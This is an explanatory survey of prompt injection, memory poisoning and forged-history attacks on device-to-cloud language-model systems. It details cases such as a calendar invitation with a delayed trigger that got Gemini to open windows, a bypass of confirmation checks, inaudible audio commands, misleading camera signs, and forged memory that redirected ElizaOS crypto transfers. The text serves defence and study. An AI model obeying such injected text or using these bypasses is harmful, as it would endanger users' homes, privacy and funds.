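# Prompt injection and data poisoning in systems where devices send context to cloud language models

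## What does a device send to a cloud language model, and where can an attacker interfere?

In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that makes a large language model follow the attacker's instruction. In data poisoning, the attacker plants false or malicious data that a system built on the model later learns from or retrieves. Both attacks are more serious when the model's output controls equipment. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) points out that an injected instruction that would only produce misleading text in a chatbot can contribute to a collision when the model plans for a robot.

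An edge device is a phone, hub, vehicle, robot or other computer close to the user that gathers data or controls equipment. Most edge devices lack the memory and processing power for a large model, so they send requests to a model on remote servers and carry out the actions it returns. Together, the device and the remote model form a cloud-edge system. *Collaborative Inference and Learning between Edge SLMs and Cloud LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many ways designers divide work between the two. The simplest arrangement, in which the device runs no language model, is enough to show where attacks enter.

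### One request through the loop

For example, a home hub might control the lights, a boiler and the front door lock, and keep a file of household notes. If someone tells it at half past ten to "get the house ready for the night", the hub has to supply the missing information, because the request doesn't specify any devices or a temperature.

Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, a study from Amazon's Alexa group, represent a smart-home request by three things: the user's words, the state of the home and the actions available. A working hub usually adds standing instructions, stored notes, a record of earlier exchanges and material from outside, such as calendar entries. Everything the device sends along with the request is the device context. In simplified form, the upload for this example looks like this:

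| Field | Content | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | How the assistant should behave in this home | The hub's maker |
| Tool descriptions | Switch a light; set the boiler; lock or unlock the front door; add a note | Hub software and add-ons |
| Request | "Get the house ready for the night" | The person speaking |
| Device state | 22:30; hall and kitchen lights on; boiler at 20°C; front door unlocked | Sensors |
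| Household notes | Boiler at 17°C overnight | Residents, and the assistant on earlier days |
| History | Last night's request, the actions taken and their results | The hub's storage |
| Incoming content | Tomorrow's calendar, with one invitation from an outside address | Anyone who can send an invitation |

Software on the device joins these fields into one prompt. In the robot that Nagaraja and colleagues analyse, a component called the prompt builder collects the task, a description of the scene, the session memory and the safety rules, and a second component sends the result to the cloud. The owner can partly control what goes in. Home Assistant, a home-automation platform that can send requests to a cloud model, has instructions on its *OpenAI* page for choosing which devices the model can reach. Its built-in interface gives the model no administrative functions.

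The model controls devices indirectly, by returning a tool call, which is a structured request for software to do something. Zhang and colleagues split such a call into an operation, a target device, an argument and a value. For the boiler these would be "set", "boiler", "temperature" and "17". The hub's code reads the call, runs it and appends the result to the list of messages. It then sends the longer list back to the model, which can request another action or finish with a sentence for the user. The sample code that Home Assistant gives developers allows up to ten rounds of this for a single user request.

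So "get the house ready" may cause several uploads, each containing the previous one plus the latest results. When the work is done, the hub stores the exchange, and perhaps a new note about the boiler, and includes them in the next evening's prompt. Text can therefore reappear in later requests long after the person who wrote it has gone.

### Why the device sends the history again

Answering a request does not change a model's weights (the numbers set during training), so the model retains nothing of the conversation. The provider's interface often retains nothing either. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes an interface that is stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation with every request. OpenAI also treats each text-generation request as independent. If a resident says "same as yesterday, but leave the hall light on", the hub must resend yesterday's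 exchange or look up and send the relevant part.

*Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) traces a security problem to where conversation history is stored. Chat services such as ChatGPT and Claude store it centrally, where outsiders have little chance to alter it. Agents, which are programs that let a model act through tools, often keep it on the user's device or with a third-party service. Anyone who can write to that storage can change the history that the model will treat as its own.

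Providers also offer to store the conversation. OpenAI's Conversations interface keeps messages, tool calls and tool outputs under a lasting identifier, and the company saves individual responses for 30 days by default. Anthropic has message threads in beta, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request, so a hub that gets one request each evening would still need its own record. Much of the table above still applies when the provider stores the conversation, because the hub still collects and uploads the sensor readings, notes and calendar.

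### One sequence of tokens

Before the model processes the upload, the provider's server converts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number, and joins the separate fields into one long sequence. Special markers show where the standing instructions end, where the user's words begin and which part came from a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) calls these markers role tags and describes the ranking that developers intend them to convey: standing instructions take priority over the user's messages, and the model may use tool output as information but should never follow instructions in it.

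The model learns this ranking in training, and no mechanism forces it to comply. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts language models with databases (David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, December 2025). A developer who queries a database in SQL can pass the user's data separately from the query, so that the database engine never executes the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. Training can make a model less likely to obey a command in a calendar entry, but David C doubts that anyone will rule this out completely, and advises designers to limit what a misled model can do.

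Ye and colleagues measured how weakly the tags mark the source of text. They wrapped identical web text in different role tags and trained classifiers on the model's internal activations, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. Then they put a short conversation about gardening, including passages of the model's own reasoning, entirely inside user tags. On average, the classifiers gave those passages an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text, which means that style outweighed the tags. The model may likewise give a calendar entry that sounds like a resident's order some of a resident's authority, even if the hub has correctly labelled the entry as outside content.

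Role markers still matter, though. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, studied forged role markers inside tool output. A server can encode such a marker either as the single reserved token that marks genuine boundaries or as several ordinary word pieces, and the visible text is the same. Encoding the forgeries as ordinary pieces lowered the attack's success rate by 39 to 66 percentage points on three of four families of open-weight models. On the fourth, Qwen3-8B, the rate fell by only 8 points, because that model could still recognise the forged turn from its wording. A provider can therefore make forged markers less effective, but text that merely sounds authoritative remains in the model's input.

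### Context as a formula

Patlan and colleagues write an agent's context in a compact form that makes the basic attacks easy to tell apart. Leaving out the time index, it is

c = (p, d, k, h)

where p is the user's prompt, d is external data, k is fixed knowledge and h is stored history. For the hub, p is the spoken request. The sensor readings, the calendar and fresh tool results belong to d. The standing instructions and tool descriptions belong to k, while h holds the earlier exchanges and, since the system rewrites them over time, the household notes.

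The model, M, assigns a probability to each possible sequence of actions given c, and the system takes the most probable one. That action a then changes the context for the next step:

c(t+1) = F(c(t), a(t))

F represents how the software updates its records. For instance, after the hub locks the door, d contains a new lock state and h contains a new entry.

An attacker inserts some change, δ, into one of the components. Writing ⊕ for "with this inserted", the attacks on context are:

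- Direct prompt injection: c* = (p ⊕ δ, d, k, h). The attacker's instruction arrives in the user's own request, because the attacker is the user, has impersonated one or has altered the request on its way.
- Indirect prompt injection: c* = (p, d ⊕ δ, k, h). The instruction sits inside content that the model was asked to process, such as the calendar invitation.
- Memory poisoning: c* = (p, d, k, h ⊕ δ). The attacker changes the stored notes or history and leaves the model's weights alone. Patlan and colleagues call this memory injection.

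One of these attacks can lead to another. For example, an invitation that gets the model to write a false household note is at first an indirect injection, with δ in d. Once the model saves the note, δ is also in h, and deleting the invitation doesn't remove it from there.

Memory poisoning is one kind of data poisoning. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) defines data poisoning to include the corruption of training data, fine-tuning data, retrieval memory and model weights. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) uses a narrower definition and treats direct changes to the weights as a separate attack, model poisoning. Data planted in a store that the system searches appear somewhere in the context c. Poisoned training data instead change the model M, which may then return a harmful action even if every field that the hub uploads is genuine.

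δ need not be an instruction at all. If someone alters the door sensor's reading from "unlocked" to "locked", the model has no reason to request the lock, and the door stays open all night. Nagaraja and colleagues describe the same kind of attack on a robot, in which an impostor service supplies false weather or map data and the planner works faithfully from it. A defence that looks only for commands hidden in text would miss this.

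### Four points of interference

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of the system's life when they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a cloud-edge system, the most important capability is being able to write data somewhere along the path. The four places where an attacker can do this are incoming content, stored state, training data and the network path.

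Incoming content is the easiest place for an attacker to interfere. In the threat model of *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), an attacker targeting Google's Gemini assistant only needs to send the victim an email or calendar invitation containing a hidden instruction. When the victim asks about new mail or upcoming meetings, the assistant processes the instruction with the victim's permissions, which can include control of doors and windows. The attacker can reach more victims by sending more invitations. Devices with cameras can be attacked in a similar way, because a person can place a written sign where the camera will see it. Nagaraja and colleagues trace how software turns such a sign into text in the prompt.

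To alter stored notes and history directly, an attacker needs write access to where they are kept. Patlan and colleagues list some realistic routes: unprotected files on the user's device, third-party cloud storage, and compromised browser extensions or plug-ins. They also cite a publicly accessible database belonging to the AI company DeepSeek that exposed chat contexts and access keys. That incident was a leak, so it is better evidence of careless storage than of tampering. An attacker without storage access can instead use a single injected message to make the agent write a false note itself.

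An attacker can poison training data without any access to the home, by publishing or contributing text that a developer later trains on. In a presentation for NIST, Vassilev put the share of data needed to induce failures at about 0.001% and called large-scale poisoning feasible. A small share of a very large collection can still be many documents, though, and the attacker cannot be sure that a developer will include them. The hub's owner can do little in response. Nagaraja and colleagues leave training-data poisoning out of their robot analysis because the operator of a robot that relies on a third party's cloud model controls neither the model's training data nor its weights.

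To attack the network path, an attacker needs a position between the components, such as a place on the same wireless network, a way to redirect the device to a false server, or control of an intermediary that relays traffic between device and provider and can read it. Changing the outgoing prompt corrupts c before the model receives it. Changing the reply is more direct, because the hub can receive "unlock" in place of "lock" even when the context and the model are both sound. Nagaraja and colleagues call this returning flow the most consequential in their architecture, since it carries the plans that become physical movement. On the link between the edge server and the robot, an attacker can also replay an old command that was valid when the server first sent it but is no longer safe.

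### Sending a message and controlling the device

Researchers who test defences usually assume an attacker with limited access. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) treats the developer's prompt as trusted and documents, web pages and tool results as untrusted. *AegisMCP* (2025), which covers intrusion detection in smart homes, assumes an attacker who can feed content to the agent but cannot tamper with the operating system kernel, the device firmware or the software that collects the monitoring data.

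Such an attacker can write only to d and must rely on the model for everything else. The model may ignore the text. Even if it obeys, the hub's own code handles the tool call before it reaches the lock, so a rule in that code against unlocking the door at night would still apply, regardless of what the invitation said.

An attacker who controls the hub faces none of this. They can rewrite p, d, k and h, delete the rule, or skip the model and send the unlock command straight to the door. They have little need for prompt injection, and no improvement to the cloud model will stop them.

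Many realistic attackers fall between these positions. Patlan and colleagues test one who can insert text into the stored context but cannot change the user's instruction, the web pages the agent reads, the system prompt, the code or anything else. Nagaraja and colleagues include a person with physical access who inserts hardware between a robot's camera and its computer, which requires no software privileges. They exclude anyone who has privileged code running at the start. These assumptions are worth checking before accepting a claim that a defence works, because a filter on incoming mail does not protect against an edited notes file, and signing the stored context does not help once the attacker can use the device's signing key.

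### What the provider can know

The provider receives a block of data and an API key. Home Assistant's OpenAI integration, for example, requires a key from the user's account. The key identifies the account to bill, but the provider cannot use it to check who is speaking in a kitchen, whether a door sensor works or who wrote a note about a boiler.

The provider also cannot assume that a message labelled as the model's own came from the model. Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves. This helps them give the model examples, but it also means that a valid request can contain a forged history. Tool results can be made up too. In the sample code on Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* page, the model requests the weather, and the client program adds an invented temperature of 30°C to the history in the same form as a real reading.

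Providers can recognise some of their own models' output. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* guide describes a cryptographic signature on blocks of Claude's reasoning, which the provider checks when the client sends the blocks back. AWS's *Thinking encryption* page describes the same check for Claude on Amazon's cloud. A valid signature shows that Claude generated the block, but not that the sensor readings and notes behind the reasoning were true. A provider that stores the whole conversation can also be confident that its copy matches what it received, though what it received may have been false.

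Some providers let the model call outside services while it is working on a request. Nagaraja and colleagues consider this riskier than calls the device makes itself, because the device never handles the exchange. A poisoned page can therefore influence the model's plan without passing through any check on the hub. Home Assistant's software flags tool calls that run elsewhere, such as at the model provider, and does not send them to its own tools. The hub can use the flag to tell that such a call took place, but not whether the returned text can be trusted.

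## How can a message, sound or image that reaches a device become a command?

When someone asks an assistant what is on the calendar this week, the software adds the entries' titles to the prompt before the user has read them. An ordinary question can therefore bring in an indirect prompt injection contained in a title. Chat messages, background speech and signs in front of a camera can also carry injections.

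The most detailed evidence about consumer devices concerns Google's Gemini assistant, because researchers attacked the version that the public was using.

### A calendar invitation that opens the windows

Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair published *Invitation Is All You Need!* in August 2025. They attacked Gemini's web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts and homes. To control a home, they put an instruction in the title of a calendar invitation.

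Gemini's design should have contained it. A central model, the orchestrator, plans each request and gives tasks to specialised agents, such as one for Google Calendar and one for Google Home. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent's working context stays private. However, the orchestrator needs the Calendar agent's output to answer the user, and that output includes the titles. The attack went as follows:

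1. The user asks about upcoming events, and the orchestrator starts the Calendar agent.
2. The Calendar agent returns the events, which puts the attacker's title in the orchestrator's context.
3. The title tells the model to do nothing until the user says an ordinary word, such as "thanks".
4. The user thanks the assistant, and the orchestrator starts the Google Home agent, which opens the windows, turns on the boiler or switches on the lights.

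The wait in step 3 was meant to get past a defence. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) explains that Google already stopped injected text from immediately activating an unrelated agent. A deferred trigger delays the action by one turn, until the user has spoken again. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had published this technique earlier as "delayed tool invocation".

The invitation also has to reach the calendar. Users can set Google Calendar to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond by email. The known-senders setting blocks strangers but may admit a colleague or former partner, and the paper includes people like these among the likely attackers. The paper assumes, without a survey, that most users keep the default setting.

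### Fourteen scenarios and their risk ratings

The paper rates 14 possible outcomes, first as the researchers found Gemini and then with a set of proposed defences in place:

| Outcome | Risk as found | Estimated risk with defences |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming the user's video through Zoom; opening windows; stealing emails; a worm that emails itself to contacts | Critical | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details; phishing | Very high | Medium |
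| Abusive replies; turning on the boiler; switching lights; locating the user | High | Low |
| Spam; deleting or adding calendar events; downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

The evidence for the 14 attacks is uneven. The disinformation case comes from Rehberger's earlier work. The worm is inferred from the email theft, and the phishing case extends a spam demonstration in which Gemini showed a clickable link. The attacks that opened other apps, such as Zoom or the browser, worked only on Android.

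The researchers adapted their ratings from ISO/SAE 21434, a car security standard. A threat's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy scores. Opening the windows is "severe" for safety, because a burglar could climb in, but "critical" for privacy, because someone could photograph the resident, so its impact is critical. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. As the paper describes it, a typical attack gets 3 for equipment (a laptop), opportunity and preparation time, and 2 for expertise, knowledge (the victim's email address) and user interaction. The average is 2.5, and anything from 2.4 upwards is "very likely". The paper reports that 73% of the threats are high to critical, but its list gives ten of 14, or 71%.

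The last column of the table is a forecast, since the researchers didn't test the defended system. They assumed that an attacker facing all the defences would need a cluster of GPUs, expertise in AI, months of work and detailed knowledge of the safeguards. Those assumptions lower the average score across the six factors to about 1.17, just under the 1.2 threshold for "moderately likely". One more point on any factor would have put the critical-impact threats back at "high".

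Google received the findings on 22 February 2025 and deployed its own defences before publication. It added confirmations for sensitive actions such as device control, stricter handling of suspicious links, and a classifier that looks for malicious instructions in content. Google says it tested these defences by rerunning the original prompts and many variations. It described the techniques as "theoretical" in its statement, but videos show them working on the live product.

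### A "yes" to a question the user didn't understand

Yair, of the security company SafeBreach, then found a way around the new defences through Android notifications. Gemini has a Utilities agent that reads notifications aloud when the user asks. Anyone who can trigger a notification through WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, SMS, Instagram or Messenger can therefore send text to the model. The attacker doesn't need a malicious app on the phone (The Hacker News, 2026).

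The injected text could control what Gemini said. In one demonstration, the assistant announced a message from the user's manager that the manager had never sent. The attacker didn't need to know a name, because they could instruct Gemini to use the name of the first real sender it found among the other notifications.

Controlling devices was harder, because Gemini refused every time Yair tried the old deferred trigger. But if Gemini asked whether to open the window and the user answered "yes", the window opened. Yair inferred that Google's check compared the user's last words with Gemini's last output to see whether a bare "yes" made sense as permission.

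The attack made Gemini ask two questions in one reply, only one of which the user would understand. It put the question about the window in a language the user didn't speak, in on-screen text that the speech software skipped, or both. The other was a harmless question in the user's own language, such as whether that was all they needed. When the user said "yes" to the harmless question, the check accepted it as consent to the hidden one. SafeBreach calls this fake context alignment. The method suits a voice assistant because Gemini turns on the microphone whenever it asks something, and a person who is driving won't look at the screen.

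With this method, SafeBreach controlled windows, a boiler and lights, opened web pages and made the phone join a Zoom meeting with its camera on. It also set up a task that would read out the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm, and saved a false detail to Gemini's long-term memory. The Zoom demonstration needed a web address that Google's Safe Browsing service rated as safe and that redirected to the app. Yair simulated this by changing the settings on the test phone. A real attacker would have to run such a site, which SafeBreach considers easy. The company published videos of the attacks but no success rates.

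These results cast doubt on the forecast in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, though they don't test it directly because Google's defences differed from those the paper assumed. Yair found the bypass by trial and error, without a GPU cluster or inside knowledge of the safeguards. Asking for confirmation also gave little protection when the user and the checking software were responding to different questions.

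SafeBreach reported the attack on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed on 14 November that improvements to its content classifier had stopped it. SafeBreach published its account on 3 June 2026. According to Antipov's Russian-language news report *Одного сообщения в WhatsApp хватит, чтобы взломать вас* (2026), users did not have to update the app.

### Content in the account and content on the phone

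In the notation of the previous section, both attacks insert δ into d, the external data, but they differ in who holds the data first. The calendar entry sits in the user's Google account, so Google stores it before Gemini reads it and could scan it on arrival. The same entry is also available on every device where the user asks about meetings. The notification comes from another company's app, and the phone collects it and supplies it to Gemini as device context. A provider may have no chance to examine such text until the phone sends it.

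The owner's controls differ too. For the calendar, an account setting determines whose invitations appear. For notifications, the controls are on the phone. Antipov notes that users can turn off Utilities in Gemini or stop the Google app from reading notifications.

Google could fix the notification attack quickly because the classifier runs on its servers. But the fix added no check to the phone, so a different assistant with permission to read notifications would still receive the same text and would depend on its own provider's defences.

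### Altered recordings

An attacker can also hide a command in a recording that the user later gives to an assistant, for example to transcribe a meeting or identify a song. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents such an attack, AudioHijack. It changes a clip slightly so that the model begins its reply with words the attacker chose. If those words form a tool call, the surrounding software may run it.

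In simplified form, the attacker looks for an altered clip d* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

E_p [ L(M(p, d*), r) ] + α · D(d*, d)

Here r is the reply the attacker wants, and L measures how far the model M is from producing it when the user's prompt is p. The attacker can't know what the user will ask, so E_p averages L over a sample of possible prompts. D measures how much the altered clip differs from the original clip, d, after some natural room echo is added to the original, and α sets the weight of that difference, so the changes sound like reverberation. The full method has another term that pushes the model to attend more to the clip than to the user's prompt.

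To run this search, the attacker needs the model's weights. Chen and colleagues used 13 open models, most of them with seven to nine billion parameters. They trained each clip on 100 prompts and tested it on 100 others. Clips meant to produce a false or unhelpful reply had average success rates of 84% to 94%, depending on the type of reply, though they worked much less often on SpeechGPT, an older model. On the three models that could use tools, clips triggered web searches, file downloads, or a calendar lookup followed by an email to the attacker, with average success between 79% and 96%. The lookup and email had the lowest average, partly because Voxtral Mini often prompted the user for confirmation before sending the email.

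The researchers then sent clips to commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. Unauthorised tool calls succeeded in 58% of trials on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and 65% on Mistral's Voxtral Mini. Clips made for the Mini succeeded in 41% of trials on the larger Voxtral Small. These rates are probably higher than an attacker would get with a fresh clip, because the team used only clips that had already worked on its local copies. The team also delivered the audio as data through an API, so the results apply to someone who uploads a recording and are weak evidence for what happens when a home hub overhears one from across the room.

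### Commands played while the user is speaking

In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who is in the same room as the user and plays a command while the user is talking to an assistant. The attacker needs no access to the model's weights. They disguised commands in ten ways, including ultrasound, noise-like distortion, very fast speech and foreign languages, and mixed them with ordinary spoken requests. They then played the mixed audio to 11 models in a sandbox that recorded tool calls without carrying them out.

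On average, the models followed the attacker's command in 49% of trials. A preview version of Gemini 3 Pro had the highest rate, 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, 27%. Flash-Lite's low rate may reflect weaker ability rather than better security, since it completed only 42% of genuine requests when there was no attack, against 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that processes audio more accurately may also pick up more of what an attacker says, so better models will not necessarily fix this problem.

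Success depended heavily on how the attack was disguised, averaging 82% for one ultrasonic method and 6% for whispering. The attacks also reduced the share of users' genuine requests that the models completed from 76% to 25%, so a victim would often have reason to suspect that something was wrong.

Liu and colleagues also tested the attack through the air. With the source half a metre from the device, the average success rate was 69% from straight ahead and 28% from the side. They then tried it on a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, with 20 volunteers from their laboratory. Inaudible commands worked about 60% of the time, and few of the volunteers noticed them. In a separate demonstration, the phone shared its live location by text message. The ultrasonic attack on the phone required a signal generator, an amplifier and a special loudspeaker, so it is harder to carry out than an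 attack sent in an invitation. The researchers informed Doubao and other vendors but do not report a fix.

*Sirens' Whisper* (2026) needs less equipment, because it plays near-ultrasonic sound through ordinary laptop or smart speakers. But the attack is meant to get forbidden answers out of a model, not to operate devices.

A system can mistake background sound for a command even when there is no attacker. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell a real command from television speech, on-screen text or a conversation between residents, using scenes acted out in a home with a television, cameras and a smart speaker. In 14 clips, the right response was to do nothing. The model-based systems each wrongly acted in zero to four of these clips, and the worst one received an automatic transcript of the speech along with the video.

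A low rate of false commands is not good evidence that a model can identify who is speaking, because a model that ignores nearly everything will also ignore the television. Three other clips did require action, and almost every system failed all three. One was a real fall, which every system missed. The sample is also so small that one mistake in 14 clips changes the error rate by seven percentage points.

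### Signs in front of a camera

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, designed signs to mislead the vision-language model of a drone or a vehicle from many viewpoints. The attacker could query the model and knew its task instructions, but not its weights. An automated search chose the wording and colours of each sign.

The physical test used a small robotic car with another robot parked in its path, so that the right command was to stop. The researchers put a printed sign either on the obstacle or beside it, and photographed the scene through the car's camera in different positions and lighting. They counted how often the model told the car to go ahead:

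| Model | No sign | Sign on the obstacle | Sign beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL2.5 8B | 17% | 54% | 42% |

In one answer, GPT-4o identified that the car could hit something, then treated the sign as evidence that it was safe to proceed. So the model can detect a danger correctly and still give more weight to the words on a sign.

Signs don't always work: in a simulated emergency landing, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded about 26% of the time with plain colours and 73% with optimised ones. In another simulation, where the model's choices steered the drone throughout the flight, a sign drew it to a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. These are all laboratory results on models that are now old, and the drone tests used no real aircraft, so they don't establish a success rate for current vehicles, which may combine a language model with other sensors and controls.

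Burbano and colleagues argue that in a closed setting, such as a household with a smart speaker, a system could refuse instructions from strangers. This is impractical on a public road, because a vehicle has to respond to a construction worker's sign even though it cannot check who the worker is.

### Device names and sensor text

Names and labels are another possible route. A hub may include the names of connected devices in its prompt, and a visitor may be able to choose the name that a phone or speaker announces on the network. There is much less evidence for this route. *What's on My Network?* (2025) gave language models misleading labels while asking them to identify household devices. In one example, the model identified a Ring doorbell from its network addresses and other details, despite a false label describing it as a smart plug.

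The label in this test contained false information but no command. The model could also compare the label with several accurate clues, and it wasn't controlling anything. A hub that has only a name to rely on might do worse, but the experiment gives no success rate for that case.

### Have real attackers used these methods?

Antipov reports no sign that anyone used the notification attack outside research. The researchers behind the calendar attacks tested them on their own accounts. *Invitation Is All You Need!* says that attacks of this general kind had rarely appeared outside research, and lists this as one reason companies had underestimated the risk.

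The absence of known victims is only weak evidence of safety, because these attacks can look like normal use. After the notification attack, for instance, the conversation history would contain a question about opening the window, followed by the user's "yes". An investigator relying on that record could easily conclude that the user had agreed to open it.

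## What happens when stored history or plans are altered before they are sent?

An attacker who can edit a hub's storage can target the assistant without sending it a message. They might change the household notes to say that the residents agreed to leave the front door unlocked on Fridays. When someone asks the hub on Friday to get the house ready for the night, the hub uploads the false note to the model along with the genuine ones, and nothing obvious marks it as false.

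In the earlier notation, direct tampering replaces h, the stored history and notes, with h ⊕ δ. Unlike a change to p or d, this change reaches the model as the device's own record, often under the same label as the model's genuine answers, and filters on incoming messages don't examine it. The attacker can also mount a rollback attack by restoring an old version of the record that was once valid.

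### Why a forged answer carries weight

According to Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Dialogue Injection Attack*, one reason a forged earlier answer can sway a model is that training text rarely contains someone agreeing to a request and then refusing it. A forged agreement therefore makes a refusal less likely.

Ye and colleagues tested the effect by forging a model's reasoning. They had an agent summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. On its own, the command succeeded in 0–2% of runs on every model but one, where it succeeded in 26%. When they added text that imitated the model's reasoning and justified the upload, the success rate rose to 56–70%.

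In a separate test with harmful chat requests, forgeries with absurd justifications worked about as often as those with plausible ones (60% and 63%). Rewording the forgeries to keep the argument but remove the model's usual style cut success from 61% to 10%. These forgeries worked despite arriving under the wrong role tag. Someone who edits stored history can also get the right tag, because the device's software adds it. A provider that signs its model's reasoning could reject a forged reasoning block, but the signature doesn't cover ordinary assistant messages.

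Models also tend to miss errors in text that they appear to have written. *Self-Correction Bench*, a 2025 benchmark, compared how well models corrected the same errors in their own output and in text from outside. The gap, which it calls the blind spot, averaged 64.5%. Making the model continue with a word that signals a correction shrank the gap by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the errors but didn't do so without that cue. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) notes that the average came from 14 open-source models, none of them reasoning models.

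A forger may not benefit from every such bias, though. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate actions for safety or correctness. The models were more lenient when an action appeared in an earlier assistant turn than when a user presented it. But this leniency shrank or disappeared when a person or a different model had written the action, as would be true of most forged entries.

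Altering the history doesn't always work. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026), researchers replaced a model's previous answer with a false claim, left no sign of the change and continued the conversation. They compared this with other ways of presenting the same falsehood, including a direct order to accept it. Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, report that models accepted the falsehood in 0.1% to 94% of cases, depending on how it was presented. Rates were highest when the text was phrased as an instruction.

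### Forged turns in an API request or a chat message

The easiest way to forge a turn is through an API, where the caller supplies the history. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used an API to add two earlier turns in which a model agreed with stereotypes. Vicuna, an open model, then agreed with further stereotypes 69% of the time on average, up from 7%.

Chat website users can write only the current message, so Wei and colleagues also imitated earlier turns inside that message. They searched automatically for labels and separators that a model would accept as boundaries between speakers. To test a format, they asked the model to repeat its last answer and checked whether it returned the forged one. The best formats succeeded 98% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 92% on Llama-3-8B, although they differed from the models' official formats. Blocking the official markers is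 therefore not enough to stop this attack.

In 2025, Meng and colleagues used forged conversations to try to get harmful answers from newer models. Within ten attempts per request, they succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-4o and 89% of those to Llama-3.1-8B. An attacker working through a website would need to know how the model marks its turns, but many developers use public formats. With about ten queries, the researchers could usually tell which of two candidate formats a model used.

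Developers can train models to resist particular forgeries. One version of the attack planted the start of a compliant answer and asked the model to continue. It succeeded on 57% of single attempts against Llama-3-8B and on none against its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, according to one of the study's two automated judges. Meng and colleagues suggest that the developer may have fixed the weakness, but a different version of the attack still worked on the successor 65% of the time. All these attacks sought forbidden text, so their success rates don't measure how often a forged turn would make a home assistant unlock a door.

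Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Meets the Web*, found the same weakness in software that businesses were already using. They examined 17 chatbot plug-ins on more than 10,000 websites. Eight of the plug-ins, which served about 8,000 of the sites, kept the conversation in the visitor's browser and accepted it back without checking for changes, so a visitor could forge earlier turns and even system messages. Such forgeries made it three to eight times easier to get a chatbot to do something its owner hadn't intended, such as writing code. The developer of the most widely used plug-in fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

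In that study the attacker owned the browser and the website was the victim. With a home hub, the attacker would have to alter someone else's record, which is harder. But in both cases the receiving software makes the mistake of accepting the client's copy of the conversation as accurate.

An attacker can also make outside data look like history. *ChatInject* (2025) imitated role tags and whole conversations inside tool output. Giovanny and colleagues cite its finding that attack success on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, rose from about 5% to 32% with forged tags.

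### ElizaOS and the redirected transfers

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, showed that altered history could lead to an unauthorised payment. They attacked ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and use social media. At the time, bots built with it managed more than $25 million. ElizaOS stored the history of all its sessions, users and connected apps in one external database and added that history to the model's context.

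The researchers began with an ordinary prompt injection. They replied to the agent on X with a request for a small transfer. The agent sent the money, first on a test network and then with real funds on the main Ethereum network. The researchers then marked outside content as data and told the model not to follow instructions in it, which stopped the attack.

The protection failed if the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, and none of the prompt-based defences the researchers tried on X then blocked the malicious request. They concluded that the model treated the request as similar to the earlier transfer in its history, which means that even an accurate record can make a malicious request look normal.

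Next, they altered the history itself by adding an entry to the database of an agent for Cosmos, a blockchain network. The entry was an instruction to send all future transfers to the attacker. When a user then requested a valid transfer to a particular address, with no injection in the request, the agent sent the tokens to the attacker's address instead.

In another test, an attacker without access to the database posted a Discord message containing a fake exchange in ElizaOS's format, followed by a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question but stored the whole message. When a different user later asked on X for a transfer, the agent sent the money to the attacker. Both history attacks took place on test networks, so the transfer of real money is evidence only for prompt injection.

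The researchers then compared prompt injection with altered memory on 135 simulated cryptocurrency tasks, using four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Against the strongest model, prompt injection almost never worked, while altered memory succeeded 55.1% of the time. Telling the models to ask the user to confirm any financial transaction before making it made prompt injection much less successful but gave much less protection against altered memory.

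The comparison is imperfect because the test software placed the altered memory next to the user's request, whereas the prompt injections appeared in tool results, which the defences labelled as data. Some of the difference may come from the text's position and labelling rather than from any special weight that models give to memory. The cause matters less to the owner of a real agent whose software also presents memory without a warning.

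Additional training worked better than warnings. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B, an open model, on examples that included altered memories. The attack's success rate fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model still did its ordinary tasks well. They tested it only on single-step tasks and on the same general kind of attack used in training, so the training may not protect as well against new kinds.

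### Changing a web agent's plan

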